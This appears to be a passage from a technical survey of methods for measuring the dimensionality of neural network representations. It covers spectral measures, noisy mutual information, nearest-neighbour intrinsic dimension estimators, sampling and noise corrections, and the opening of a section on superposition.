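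Text can't represent Gaussian samples exactly, because there are only countably many finite strings and a Gaussian distribution gives any countable set probability zero. Santoso and colleagues therefore give a version for strings. They clip each number to the range from −m to m, round it to a grid with spacing 1/m, and rescale the result to unit variance. This leaves finitely many values, which strings can represent. The covariance matrix is still exactly the identity, so the participation ratio is still exactly D. A large enough m brings the distribution as close to a Gaussian as desired, measured by the average squared distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

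The choice of views matters more. The construction works because both views contain the same irrelevant U. If one view is the clean sentence, it contains no U, and perfect agreement forces the representation to depend on C alone. The encoder must then either output a constant or retain something about the sentence, though possibly not much. For example, if C has two independent parts and the encoder encodes only the first, the representations of the two views still agree perfectly, but the second part is lost.

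The theorem shows that these objectives permit such an encoder, but Santoso and colleagues don't claim that training would find one. A real network would have to learn to favor the irrelevant numbers.

### When a higher effective rank makes a readout worse

Santoso and colleagues also analyse a representation that keeps all the information but whose shape affects how well *ridge regression* can read it out. Ridge regression chooses linear weights that minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty equal to a constant μ times the sum of the squared weights.

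Let G₁, …, G_d be independent standard normal factors, and let the target be θ₁G₁ + … + θ_dG_d, possibly with unpredictable noise. The representation stores factor i as √λᵢ·Gᵢ, where the variances λᵢ are positive and sum to d. Dividing by √λᵢ recovers each factor exactly, so changing the variances does not change the information the representation retains.

To reproduce θᵢGᵢ in full, the readout needs a weight of θᵢ/√λᵢ, which is large if the variance is small. The penalty makes it settle for √λᵢ·θᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) instead, which reproduces only the fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) of the term. The missing fraction is μ/(λᵢ + μ), so the error on top of the unpredictable noise is

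R = μ² Σ θᵢ² / (λᵢ + μ)².

Santoso and colleagues work this out for two directions and μ = 1.

| | Variances (1.8, 0.2) | Variances (1.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 1.3841 | 1.9601 |
| Error if the target is the first factor | 0.1276 | 0.2066 |
| Error if the target is the second factor | 0.6944 | 0.3086 |

The effective rank rises by the same amount for both targets. The readout gets worse for the first target and better for the second because variance has moved from one direction to the other.

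For targets that use both factors, the outcome depends on η, the first factor's share of the squared coefficients. If a is the larger variance and b the smaller, evening them out slightly increases the error when η exceeds

(a + 1)³ / [(a + 1)³ + (b + 1)³].

This threshold is 0.93 at variances (1.8, 0.2) and 0.65 at (1.2, 0.8), so a target with η = 0.8 starts below it and ends above it. As the variances even out, the target's error first falls from 0.241 to about 0.217, then rises to 0.227 at (1.2, 0.8) and 0.25 when the variances are equal. Effective rank is therefore negatively related to error in one part of the range and positively related in another.

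The result's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed penalty. As μ goes to zero, the extra error vanishes for any fixed set of positive variances. With μ = 0.01, the worst figure in the table drops from 0.6944 to about 0.002. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, and under that assumption a researcher who retunes the penalty for each representation would see little of this effect. With few training examples, some penalty usually helps, so part of the effect may remain in practice.

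The same analysis also gives an argument for flat spectra. If you don't know which target a readout must predict, the worst case is a target that lies entirely along the direction with the least variance. Equal variances minimise that worst-case error, at 0.25 in the two-dimensional example. An isotropic representation is therefore a sensible choice for unknown tasks, though it can be a poor one for a known task.

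The penalty can also be interpreted as noise. If the readout has no penalty but independent noise of variance μ disturbs every coordinate, the noise adds μ times the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error, so the readout ends up with the same weights as it would with the penalty. A direction is hard to use when its variance is small compared with μ, whether μ is a penalty or a noise level.

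### Information at a stated noise level

*Mutual information* measures how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It doesn't change under smooth invertible maps, so it seems ideal for separating information loss from rescaling. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes a serious drawback of this invariance: without noise, mutual information can't distinguish an orderly function from a scrambled one.

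Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a noiseless layer with a strictly increasing activation function has infinite mutual information with a continuous input. With a discrete input, the mutual information almost always equals the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned. Earlier papers had reported that mutual information fell during training, but they had estimated it by sorting activations into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that these estimates fell as the activations clustered more tightly.

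Goldfeld and colleagues make the mutual information meaningful by adding independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron. It is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable despite the noise.

For a Gaussian signal the calculation is exact. A Gaussian variable with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v) bits. The information that gets through is the entropy of signal plus noise minus the entropy of the noise alone. For a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ and noise variance σ², the constants cancel, leaving half the logarithm of (λᵢ + σ²)/σ². Adding up the directions gives

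information = Σ ½ log₂(1 + λᵢ/σ²).

With a noise variance of 0.01, the two spectra from the ridge example carry about 5.9 and 6.6 bits. The flatter spectrum carries more in total, but it carries less in the first direction (3.46 bits, down from 3.75) and more in the second (3.17 bits, up from 2.20), the same trade-off as in the ridge errors.

Real activations aren't Gaussian, but the formula still gives an upper bound, because a Gaussian signal transmits at least as much information through the same Gaussian noise as any other signal with the same covariance matrix. The sum is therefore the layer's *capacity* at that covariance. It also bounds the information the noisy layer carries about any variable, such as a word or a label, since that can't exceed the information the layer carries in total.

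In the three-bit example, with noise of standard deviation 0.05, the third axis of encoding C has a capacity of about 0.007 bits, so no readout can recover more than a tiny fraction of the third bit. Encoding D has a variance of 5.25 on its single axis and a capacity of about 5.5 bits, which is more than enough for all three bits.

A representation can have a high capacity without containing the right information. With 100 dimensions, unit variances and a noise variance of 0.01, the encoder that outputs only U has a capacity of 333 bits but retains no information about the sentence.

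Capacity also depends on absolute scale, which does not affect the effective rank or participation ratio. Seventy directions with a variance of one millionth each have an effective rank of 70 but a capacity of 0.005 bits at the same noise level. A single direction with unit variance has an effective rank of 1 and a capacity of 3.3 bits.

Stretching one of the hundred unit-variance coordinates a hundredfold changes the capacity only if the noise is added after the stretch. In that case the capacity rises from 333 to about 340 bits, even though the participation ratio collapses. Noise added before the stretch is enlarged along with the signal, so the capacity stays at 333 bits. When noise differs between directions, a flat spectrum no longer maximizes capacity for a fixed total signal variance. For example, with noise variances of 0.01 and 1 and a total signal variance of 2, an even split carries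 3.83 bits, while giving the quieter direction about three quarters of the signal variance carries 3.91 bits.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of the network during training from noise that an analyst adds only for the measurement. When the noise is part of the network, capacity limits what the later layers can use. When the analyst adds it, capacity describes how far apart the activations lie at a scale the analyst picked, so the choice of scale needs its own justification.

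One way to justify adding noise is to test how much the network tolerates. Goldfeld and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers with different amounts of internal noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely raised the average number of validation errors, from 50 without noise to 51, but 0.2 raised it to 86 and 0.5 to about 2,200.

Estimating entropy, rather than just setting an upper limit, takes many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed for a good estimate of a noisy layer's entropy grows exponentially with the layer's width. For one small network, their worst-case guarantee required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more samples didn't change the estimate.

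Exact recovery of a prompt depends on the spacing between states, as the formula depends on variance. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their reconstruction algorithm tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at each position. This condition doesn't involve the layer's dimension.

### True and estimated intrinsic dimension

Across the many image and language models tested, nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. Some researchers interpret this pattern as the network forming abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true intrinsic dimension can't follow this pattern, because it never rises from one layer to the next.

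Their definition of dimension uses ever smaller neighbourhoods. Let P(x, r) be the probability that a data point lies within distance r of x. On a d-dimensional surface, this probability shrinks in proportion to rᵈ, so the *pointwise dimension* at x is

d(x) = limit of log P(x, r) / log r, as r goes to 0.

The proof requires each layer to be *Lipschitz*, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual connections and normalisation are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. Discontinuous operations, such as hard rounding or selecting the top k values, are not Lipschitz.

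A Lipschitz layer f sends every point within a small distance r of x to a point within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. More probability in a small ball means a lower dimension. The radii differ by the factor L, but log L becomes negligible next to log r as r shrinks, so the dimension at f(x) is at most the dimension at x. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition, and for data that lie on several separate surfaces.

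Researchers already knew that these estimators underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it grew. Researchers commonly treated an estimate as a lower bound and trusted comparisons between layers, which works only if the bias is similar in each layer. If the estimate rises from one layer to another when the true dimension cannot rise, the bias must have changed.

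Even a genuine fall in dimension would not always prove that information was lost. A Lipschitz map can unroll the Koch curve, a fractal with a dimension of about 1.26, onto a straight segment of dimension 1 while keeping every point distinct.

Schulte and Rügamer show a stronger result for language models, that the true dimension is zero in every layer. Because a vocabulary is finite, all possible prompts can be listed one after another, and so can the states they produce. If a state has positive probability c, every ball around it has probability at least c, however small the ball. As r shrinks to zero, log P(x, r) therefore stays bounded while log r goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero.

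This makes the exact intrinsic dimension useless for diagnosing collapse in a language model, because the dimension is zero both when the model gives every prompt its own state and when it maps all prompts to a single vector.

Schulte and Rügamer exempt images, arguing that light varies continuously and pixels are only a technical approximation to it. This idealisation is reasonable, but it is a choice, because the image files a network receives are also a finite set.

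### What the estimates track

Schulte and Rügamer passed 10,000 Wikipedia-based prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what affects the estimates. In every layer, they took the state at each prompt's last position and applied Gride at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

Changes in the distances between neighbours explain the rise. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards 1, and these estimators give high estimates when the ratios are near 1. For example, a point whose two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1 gives, on its own, a TwoNN estimate of about 10.5. If both distances grow by 2, the ratio becomes 3.1/3 and the estimate rises to about 30.5. In later layers the more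 distant neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates dipped.

Schulte and Rügamer looked for a cause of this spreading and found that the length of the state vectors grew along with the neighbour distances. The number of neurons couldn't be responsible, since all three models have 4,096 in every layer. The average cosine similarity between states also hardly changed across layers, staying near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

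Growth in vector length does not fully explain why the dimension estimates rise. Multiplying every state by three would triple both distances in the example and leave their ratio, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. To raise the estimate, the growth has to increase the distances between near neighbours by a larger proportion than those between distant ones. The explanation also fits poorly with convolutional image networks, where vector lengths tended to shrink with depth but the dimension estimates still rose in the early layers.

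Spectral entropy followed the estimates more consistently. After subtracting the mean, Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. It rose and fell with the dimension estimates in all three language models, and behaved similarly in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread across linear directions. Their evidence is that the curves look similar, and they leave a formal explanation to later work. If they are right, the neighbour-based estimates in these models provide much the same information as the spectrum, so agreement between the two only weakly confirms either.

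### Objections to the contradiction

The theorem concerns the limit as distance goes to zero, while an estimate from 10,000 prompts can reflect only the distances that occur among them. A Lipschitz map can raise the dimension measured at a finite scale. For example, a sheet of paper 0.1 mm thick is three-dimensional but looks two-dimensional at a scale of 1 cm. Stretching its thickness a thousandfold turns it into a block 10 cm deep, which looks three-dimensional at the same scale.

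This objection is sound, and Schulte and Rügamer's own derivation supports it. They show that the estimators approach the true dimension only as the sample grows without limit and the neighbour distances shrink to zero. With text, a growing sample would eventually repeat prompts. The estimates can therefore accurately describe geometry at a particular scale. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) takes a similar position, separating an estimator's behaviour from the true dimension and using layer-by-layer curves to study geometry.

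A finite-scale dimension is no better than a participation ratio as a measure of information. Stretching a sheet of paper into a block is invertible, so it adds no recoverable information, and squashing the block back into a sheet loses none if there is no noise. As with capacity, the dimension means little unless its scale is stated.

The other objection concerns which activations the theorem covers. The theorem compares a layer's output with its entire input. In a language model, the last position's state depends on the previous layer's states at all positions up to that point, not just on its own. Suppose two positions hold independent continuous values a and b. The last state starts as b, with dimension 1. If attention copies a into a spare coordinate, the last state becomes (a, b), with dimension 2. This is consistent with the theorem because the two positions together had dimension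 2 from the start.

Real models do something similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last position starts with a single token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, and in later layers its state depends on the whole prompt. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the states spread out because the model is adding context to them. The same issue arises in their vision transformers, where they measured the CLS token, an extra position that collects information about the image. It starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension is initially zero and cannot fall at first.

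The layer-by-layer theorem therefore doesn't show that a rising estimate at a single position is wrong. It applies more directly to the convolutional networks, where the measurements use a layer's full set of activations. For language models, the argument from countable prompts is stronger because it holds at every position. It shows that no positive estimate can be the exact intrinsic dimension, whether the estimate rises or falls.

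## Simulations with a known answer: sample size and noise floors

Nobody knows the correct dimensionality of a trained network's representations, so a wrong estimate is hard to spot. Errors are easier to detect in a simulation because whoever generates the data chooses the dimension. Simulations and simple calculations show that too few inputs can make a participation ratio more than three times too low, and that mild noise can make a nearest-neighbour estimate about eighteen times too high. Neither error depends on what the layer has kept or lost.

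### Too few inputs

A small sample limits every spectral estimate. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that N points always fit into a flat space of N − 1 dimensions, so 200 inputs can't give a layer of 768 neurons a rank above 199. The participation ratio suffers well before that limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate law for it:

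1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

Here P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of neurons observed, and γ is the participation ratio that unlimited inputs and neurons would give. The 1/Q term matters for brain recordings, where electrodes pick up only a small part of the population. In an artificial network we can record the whole layer, and we want to know about that layer rather than an infinitely wide one, so we can drop 1/Q and let γ be the layer's own participation ratio.

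If that ratio is 500, the estimate is about 333 with 1,000 inputs and about 143 with 200. Someone who measured one checkpoint with 1,000 inputs and a later one with 200 would see a 57% drop in a network that hadn't changed.

Using 200 inputs both times removes the false collapse but makes a real one harder to see. If the true ratio halves from 500 to 250, the estimate falls only 22%, from 143 to 111.

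The law is simple to explain when every activation vector has length 1 and the activations average to zero. The participation ratio then equals P² divided by the sum of squared dot products over all P² ordered pairs of inputs. For two different inputs, the squared dot product averages 1/γ, where γ is the true ratio. The sum also includes each input paired with itself, and those dot products are always 1. With 200 inputs and a true ratio of 500, the 200 self-pairs add 200 to the sum and the other 39,800 pairs add about 80. The estimate is therefore 40,000/280, or about 143.

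If the vectors differ in length, the longest ones dominate the estimate, which lowers the effective number of inputs. In the general version of the law, Chun and colleagues account for this by multiplying P by a factor ψ, the square of the mean squared length divided by the mean fourth power of the length. If 10 of 1,000 inputs produce vectors ten times as long as the rest, ψ is about 0.039, and the 1,000 inputs count as about 39. The uncorrected estimate then can't go much above 39, however many directions the layer uses.

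### Leaving out the self-pairs

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over products whose inputs are all different. This makes the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio each correct on average. Their ratio is still biased, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages, but this bias is usually small. Subtracting each neuron's mean introduces products of three and four different inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs.

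The correction assumes that the inputs are independent draws, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of the activations or the function that produces them. A thousand words from twenty articles aren't independent, because two words from the same article resemble each other more than two words picked at random, and such pairs act partly like self-pairs. The correction also can't make up for a poor choice of inputs. A thousand sentences about chess give a good estimate of the layer's dimensionality on chess, but not on text in general. For samples that contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions, Chun and colleagues describe a version that gives more weight to inputs of under-represented kinds.

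They offer a matching correction for neurons, which averages over products of different neurons, but it is the wrong choice for a fully recorded layer. A layer of 768 independent neurons with equal variance has a participation ratio of 768. The neuron correction treats these neurons as a sample from an unlimited population of independent neurons, so its estimate grows without bound. Correcting only for the inputs avoids this.

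To test the method, Chun and colleagues built activations from 50 random factors, so the true dimensionality was 50. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The fully corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over most of both ranges, with a slight bias at very small sizes. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law gives an uncorrected estimate of about 29. They also added noise, but its variance was 0.2, compared with 50 for the signal in each activation, so the simulation mainly tests the sampling correction.

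They then applied it to the language model Llama 3, using the state at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The true value is unknown here, so the test can only show whether an estimate stabilizes as sentences are added. The input-corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences. The uncorrected one was far too low with a tenth of the sentences, though it kept the general rise and fall across layers. Comparing layers at equal sample size is therefore safer than relying on any single value, but the uncorrected curve still flattened finer changes between layers that the corrected one showed.

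The correction works because the participation ratio depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. It does not apply to the effective rank and RankMe, which depend on the logarithm of every share. The usual check for those two is to compute them on increasingly large samples and see whether they level off.

### Noise in every direction

More inputs don't help if the activations contain noise. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons might have ten directions that each carry a signal with variance 1, plus independent noise with variance 0.01 in all 1,000 dimensions. The noise has only a hundredth of the signal's variance along each signal direction, but its total variance across all dimensions is 10, the same as the signal's.

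The covariance matrix now has ten eigenvalues of 1.01 and 990 of 0.01. They add up to 20, and their squares add up to 10.3, so the participation ratio is 400/10.3, or about 39. The effective rank is about 194 and RankMe is about 880, while the correct answer is 10. RankMe does worst because it takes the square roots of the eigenvalues, which raises the noise in each direction from a hundredth of the signal to a tenth.

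The next table shows what happens if the layer loses signal directions while the noise stays the same.

| Signal directions left | Participation ratio | Effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 194 | 880 |
| 5 | 43 | 317 | 936 |
| 1 | 108 | 720 | 986 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three estimates rise as the signal disappears, and complete collapse gives the highest possible values. This is how the collapsed encoder that Sun and colleagues measured could have a higher effective rank than their working encoders.

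It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake a drop in noise for a collapse, even though less noise makes the layer easier to read. If the noise variance drops from 0.01 to 0.001 and the signal stays intact, the participation ratio falls from 39 to 12, the effective rank from 194 to 20, and RankMe from 880 to 566.

### Measuring each input twice

We can remove most of this error if we can measure the same inputs twice with independent noise. We multiply a neuron's value in one run by its value in the other. A positive error in one run is as likely to be paired with a negative error in the other as with a positive one, so the noise cancels on average, leaving only the squared signal. An estimate built from these products is called a *split-half estimate*. Chun and colleagues combine it with their sampling correction, adapting a method that Stringer and colleagues used on recordings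 from mouse visual cortex.

Averaging the runs before computing the participation ratio is simpler but less effective. In the example with ten signal directions, averaging two runs gives about 22, and averaging ten still gives about 12. The split-half estimate needs only two runs and approaches 10 as the number of inputs grows.

In the denominator of their formula, Chun and colleagues multiply the values of two different neurons from the same run, so the noise cancels only if it is independent from neuron to neuron. Their simulated noise meets this condition, but noise from dropout in an earlier layer of a neural network doesn't, because silencing one neuron there disturbs many neurons in the next layer at once. If the ten signal directions come with noise of variance 10 along one further direction, spread over many neurons, the formula gives about 100/110, or 0.9, even though a participation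 ratio can't be below 1.

It is safer to compute the covariance of each pair of neurons using one neuron's activity from the first run and the other's from the second. The resulting matrix can replace the ordinary covariance matrix, and in the same example it leads to the correct value of 10.

No arrangement removes an error that both runs share, because anything that repeats exactly every time counts as signal. Chun and colleagues give slow drift in brain recordings as an example. They suggest averaging over more pairs of runs, but this helps only if the error differs between runs.

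### When a direction is too weak to see

Without a second measurement, one can try to separate signal from noise using the spectrum alone, but random-matrix theory gives a limit on how well this can work.

Suppose 768 neurons carry nothing but independent noise of variance 1. The true eigenvalues are all 1. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, however, chance correlations between neurons spread the eigenvalues out. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967, says that for n neurons and N inputs, both large, they fill the range

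(1 − √(n/N))² to (1 + √(n/N))²,

which here runs from 0.015 to 3.52. A plot of these eigenvalues slopes steadily downwards and looks like a layer with a few strong directions and many weak ones. The participation ratio is about 434 rather than 768. Counting the eigenvalues above the average, a rule that Binnie and colleagues trace to Kaiser, would keep hundreds of directions of pure noise.

The upper end of the range, the *Marchenko–Pastur edge*, is a better cutoff because noise of this kind is unlikely to produce an eigenvalue clearly above 3.52. But a real signal's eigenvalue may not reach the edge. If we add a signal of variance s along one direction, its eigenvalue separates from the noise only when s exceeds √(n/N), which is 0.88 here. Statisticians call this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

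| Signal variance (noise variance 1) | True eigenvalue | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine between true and estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.52 (the edge) | about 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.15 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.92 | 0.84 |

The last column shows that finding an eigenvalue is easier than finding its direction. A signal with twice the noise variance stands out clearly in the spectrum, but its estimated direction overlaps only moderately with the true one. Deleting the estimated direction to test whether the network needs the signal would therefore leave much of the signal in place.

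Detecting a signal in the spectrum takes more than n/s² inputs, where n is the number of neurons and s is the signal's variance relative to the noise variance. In a layer of 768 neurons, a signal with s = 0.5 takes about 3,100 inputs. The third bit in encoding C had 1% of the noise variance under the noise used earlier, so detecting it in a layer of that size would take over 7.6 million. Its absence from a spectrum of 1,000 inputs is therefore no evidence that the layer has lost it. This threshold applies only to the spectrum. A readout can find weaker signals in the same data because it uses labels.

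### Shuffled data as a baseline

The formula for the edge assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron, which is seldom true of real layers. *Parallel analysis* replaces the formula with a simulation. Binnie and colleagues describe a version by Buja and Eyuboglu that shuffles each column of the representation matrix separately. This preserves each neuron's values, and therefore its variance, but breaks the link between neurons. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range for the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on. One then keeps the directions whose real eigenvalues exceed their shuffled counterparts.

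Parallel analysis tests whether neurons correlate with each other, not whether they carry information. In encoding A, three neurons hold three independent bits. Shuffling the columns doesn't change the statistics, so parallel analysis finds no significant direction, even though the encoding has lost no information. Parallel analysis also counts correlated noise as structure.

Parallel analysis can also miss a real signal when another direction dominates. Suppose our 768 neurons have noise of variance 1 and share one strong signal that adds 10 to the variance of each. After shuffling, the neurons look like independent noise of variance 11, and the edge of the shuffled spectrum rises to about 39. A second signal with variance 20 has a sample eigenvalue of about 22, which is far above the true noise edge of 3.52 but below the shuffled edge, so parallel analysis misses it. Removing the dominant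 direction and shuffling again would reveal it.

With two runs, a more useful baseline than shuffling the neurons is to shuffle which input in the second run is paired with which input in the first. This preserves all correlations between neurons within each run and breaks only the repetition across runs. Directions that exceed this baseline carry repeatable information about the input.

### Nearest-neighbour estimates at known dimensions

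Simulations also show how much neighbour-based estimates can understate high dimensions. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, drew 32,000 points uniformly from cubes of up to 50 dimensions. For two dimensions, the Gride estimator gave 1.97 using the first and second neighbours and 1.98 using the 16th and 32nd. For 50 dimensions, the corresponding estimates were 34 and 30.

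Doimo attributes the shortfall to the boundary. The method assumes that neighbours surround a point evenly, but a point near a face of the cube has neighbours mostly on one side. In a square, 4% of the points lie within a hundredth of the side length from an edge, while in a 50-dimensional cube 64% lie that close to a face.

Confidence intervals do not reveal this error. For points spread evenly over two dimensions, the estimate from the 256th and 512th neighbours was 1.930 ± 0.001, an error seventy times the stated uncertainty. The interval reflects random variation under the model's assumptions, and it narrows when more distant neighbours are used, even as those assumptions fail.

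Noise pushes dimension estimates up. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a test of the TwoNN estimator on spheres of one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space, with 500 points and noise of scale 0.05. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high. For a circle, which has one dimension, TwoNN gave 18.7. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from its own dimension estimates for trained networks.

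A rough calculation shows why the estimate for the circle was so far off. If the circle has a radius of 1, its 500 points are spaced about 0.013 apart. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates separates two points by about 0.4, some thirty times that spacing. The nearest neighbours are then the points whose noise happens to be similar, so the estimator measures the dimension of the noise.

Chun and colleagues tried to solve this by applying their corrected participation ratio to small balls of neighbouring points, measured twice. On simulated data with a signal about 3.3 times as strong as the noise, their estimate approached the true local dimension as the balls shrank, while TwoNN's was far too high. The method needs at least four points in each ball and takes longer to run.

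Newer estimators haven't removed the difficulty. *eDCF* (2025) introduces an estimator that often beats TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator on large, noisy samples. With 64,000 points and only 1% noise, the new estimator found the exact dimension for a third of the benchmark shapes, and its average error was about 3.5 dimensions. *Concentration bounds for intrinsic dimension estimation using Gaussian kernels* (2025) compares three variants of another approach on simple shapes of two to four dimensions, and no variant was best in every case.

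### Looking for a plateau

Using larger neighbourhoods is one response to noise, but larger neighbourhoods are less flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) explain in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that a curved surface resembles a flat space close to any point and less so further away. A sheet rolled into a spiral looks two-dimensional within a small neighbourhood, but a neighbourhood that reaches the next turn of the roll contains points at different depths and looks three-dimensional.

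Researchers therefore compute the estimate at many scales and look for a *plateau*, a range over which it hardly changes. Doimo did this for a one-dimensional spiral of 20,000 points with added noise in the plane. The estimate was 2 when neighbours were closer than one standard deviation of the noise, and 1 when they were more than about ten standard deviations apart. TwoNN can reach larger scales only by discarding points, and its estimate was still closer to 2 than to 1 at an average neighbour distance of four standard deviations. Gride, which keeps all the points, gave an estimate closer to 1 from about three standard deviations.

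The spiral's curve has one plateau at 2 and another at 1, and nothing in the curve indicates which is the signal. We know the answer because we know the size of the noise. In a trained network, a variable stored at a very small scale would produce the same curve as noise. If the plane's second dimension carried a real variable instead of noise, choosing the plateau at 1 would discard it. A scale analysis can show the scale at which a direction appears, but not whether it carries information.

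Many real datasets have no clear plateau. For handwritten images of the digit 1, Doimo found that estimates fell from 13 to 8 as the neighbourhoods grew. His estimates for ResNet152, an image classifier, used 90,000 pictures and also fell steadily as the neighbourhoods grew, most of all in the layers where they were high. Noise could cause such a fall, but so could the boundary effect, since the estimate for the noise-free 50-dimensional cube also dropped at larger scales.

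In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the same decline across many vision models. Models with lower dimension estimates tended to classify images better, and the relation was strongest for small neighbourhoods. Because a small neighbourhood also contains fewer points, they repeated the analysis on random samples of matching size and concluded that the amount of data didn't explain the effect. This is a correlation between models, but it is a reason not to assume that a low dimension means damage.

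The correct dimension is occasionally known for a trained network. In *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate the weights of networks that simulate a physical system with two adjustable constants. The model's internal code had 16 dimensions available, and the Levina–Bickel estimator gave 2.01. Two autoencoders, which learn to compress and reproduce the same weights, gave 3.68 and 4.88. Göbel and colleagues regard these values as inflated, but they needn't be estimation errors, because an autoencoder has to reproduce details of the weights unrelated to the two constants. If so, the first model's estimate is lowest because it discarded those details.

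All these methods assume a limit on how sharply the surface bends. Binnie and colleagues note that a one-dimensional curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can twist freely. Intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution behind a dataset, not the dataset itself, and a sample can reveal it only if the surface is smooth enough.

### What counts as noise in a deterministic network

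Most trained networks give the same activations each time they receive the same input. Running the same inputs twice therefore produces two identical tables, and all the variation would count as signal in a split-half estimate. Two independent measurements require a change between the runs, and the choice of change determines what counts as noise.

The narrowest choice is to count only numerical error as noise. To measure it, the second run should use a different batch size, hardware or number format, which changes the rounding. An identical run could reproduce the rounding errors exactly, and they would be mistaken for signal. Comparing runs that round differently would be the right test for the collapsed encoder that Sun and colleagues measured.

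For a network trained with dropout, running each input twice with different random dropout masks shows which differences between inputs persist under the noise that the network learned to tolerate. This noise is correlated across neurons, so the covariance should be computed between neurons from different runs, as above.

Noise can also be defined more broadly to include variation due to context. One can record the representations of the same word in two unrelated sentences, or of the same object in two photographs, then attribute whatever repeats to the word or object and treat the rest as noise. This works for testing whether a layer still distinguishes words. It is wrong for testing whether the layer represents whole sentences, because it removes the information of interest. Two paraphrases of each sentence would be a better pair for that test. The two members of a pair must also share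 nothing irrelevant. If both sentences come from the same article, the article's topic repeats too and is mistaken for part of the word's representation.

Some layers contain repeated measurements. Doimo found that in wide image classifiers, the neurons of the last hidden layer split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. Two random halves of such a layer therefore give two measurements of each input from a single run. He observed this only in networks that had reached zero training error with regularisation (training penalties on needless complexity). Without that redundancy, each half holds signals that the other lacks, and the estimate would discard them as noise. The halves also contain different neurons, so the two tables need aligning first.

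Retraining the network from another random seed tests which structure training reliably produces, rather than what one network encodes. Oskin, for example, has applied split-half estimates to networks trained from different seeds. A variable that only one network encodes may still be readable from that network, so its failure to appear across seeds doesn't show that a particular network has lost anything.

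We can distinguish encoding C from the modified encoding B, whose extra neuron outputs only noise, by measuring each input twice. The spectrum could not separate them. With 1,000 inputs and fresh noise in B's extra neuron each time, the covariance between the two runs is 0.000025 for C's third neuron and 0 ± 0.0000008 for B's extra neuron.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to C leaves the covariance between runs at 0.000025 on average, but with 1,000 inputs the standard error is about 0.00008, which hides the signal. With 100,000 inputs the standard error drops to about 0.000008, and the covariance is about three standard errors above zero. A readout given each input once still does little better than guessing, so with enough inputs a split-half estimate can detect a signal that is too weak for the network to use in a single pass.

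## Superposition: many features in few dimensions

You can't determine how many variables a layer stores from its covariance matrix, even one measured without noise or sampling error. The gap between the estimated dimensionality and the number of variables is widest in *superposition*, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A *feature* is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction, such as a curve in a picture or a famous person's name in a text. The stronger the property, the further the activation vector extends along that direction.

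### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented their own. They trained small networks to squeeze these features through a narrow layer and read them back:

1. Generate an input x that lists the strengths of n features. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
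2. Compute the hidden layer h = Wx, which has only m neurons, fewer than n. Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
3. Read the features back with the same matrix, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b holds one adjustable offset per feature.
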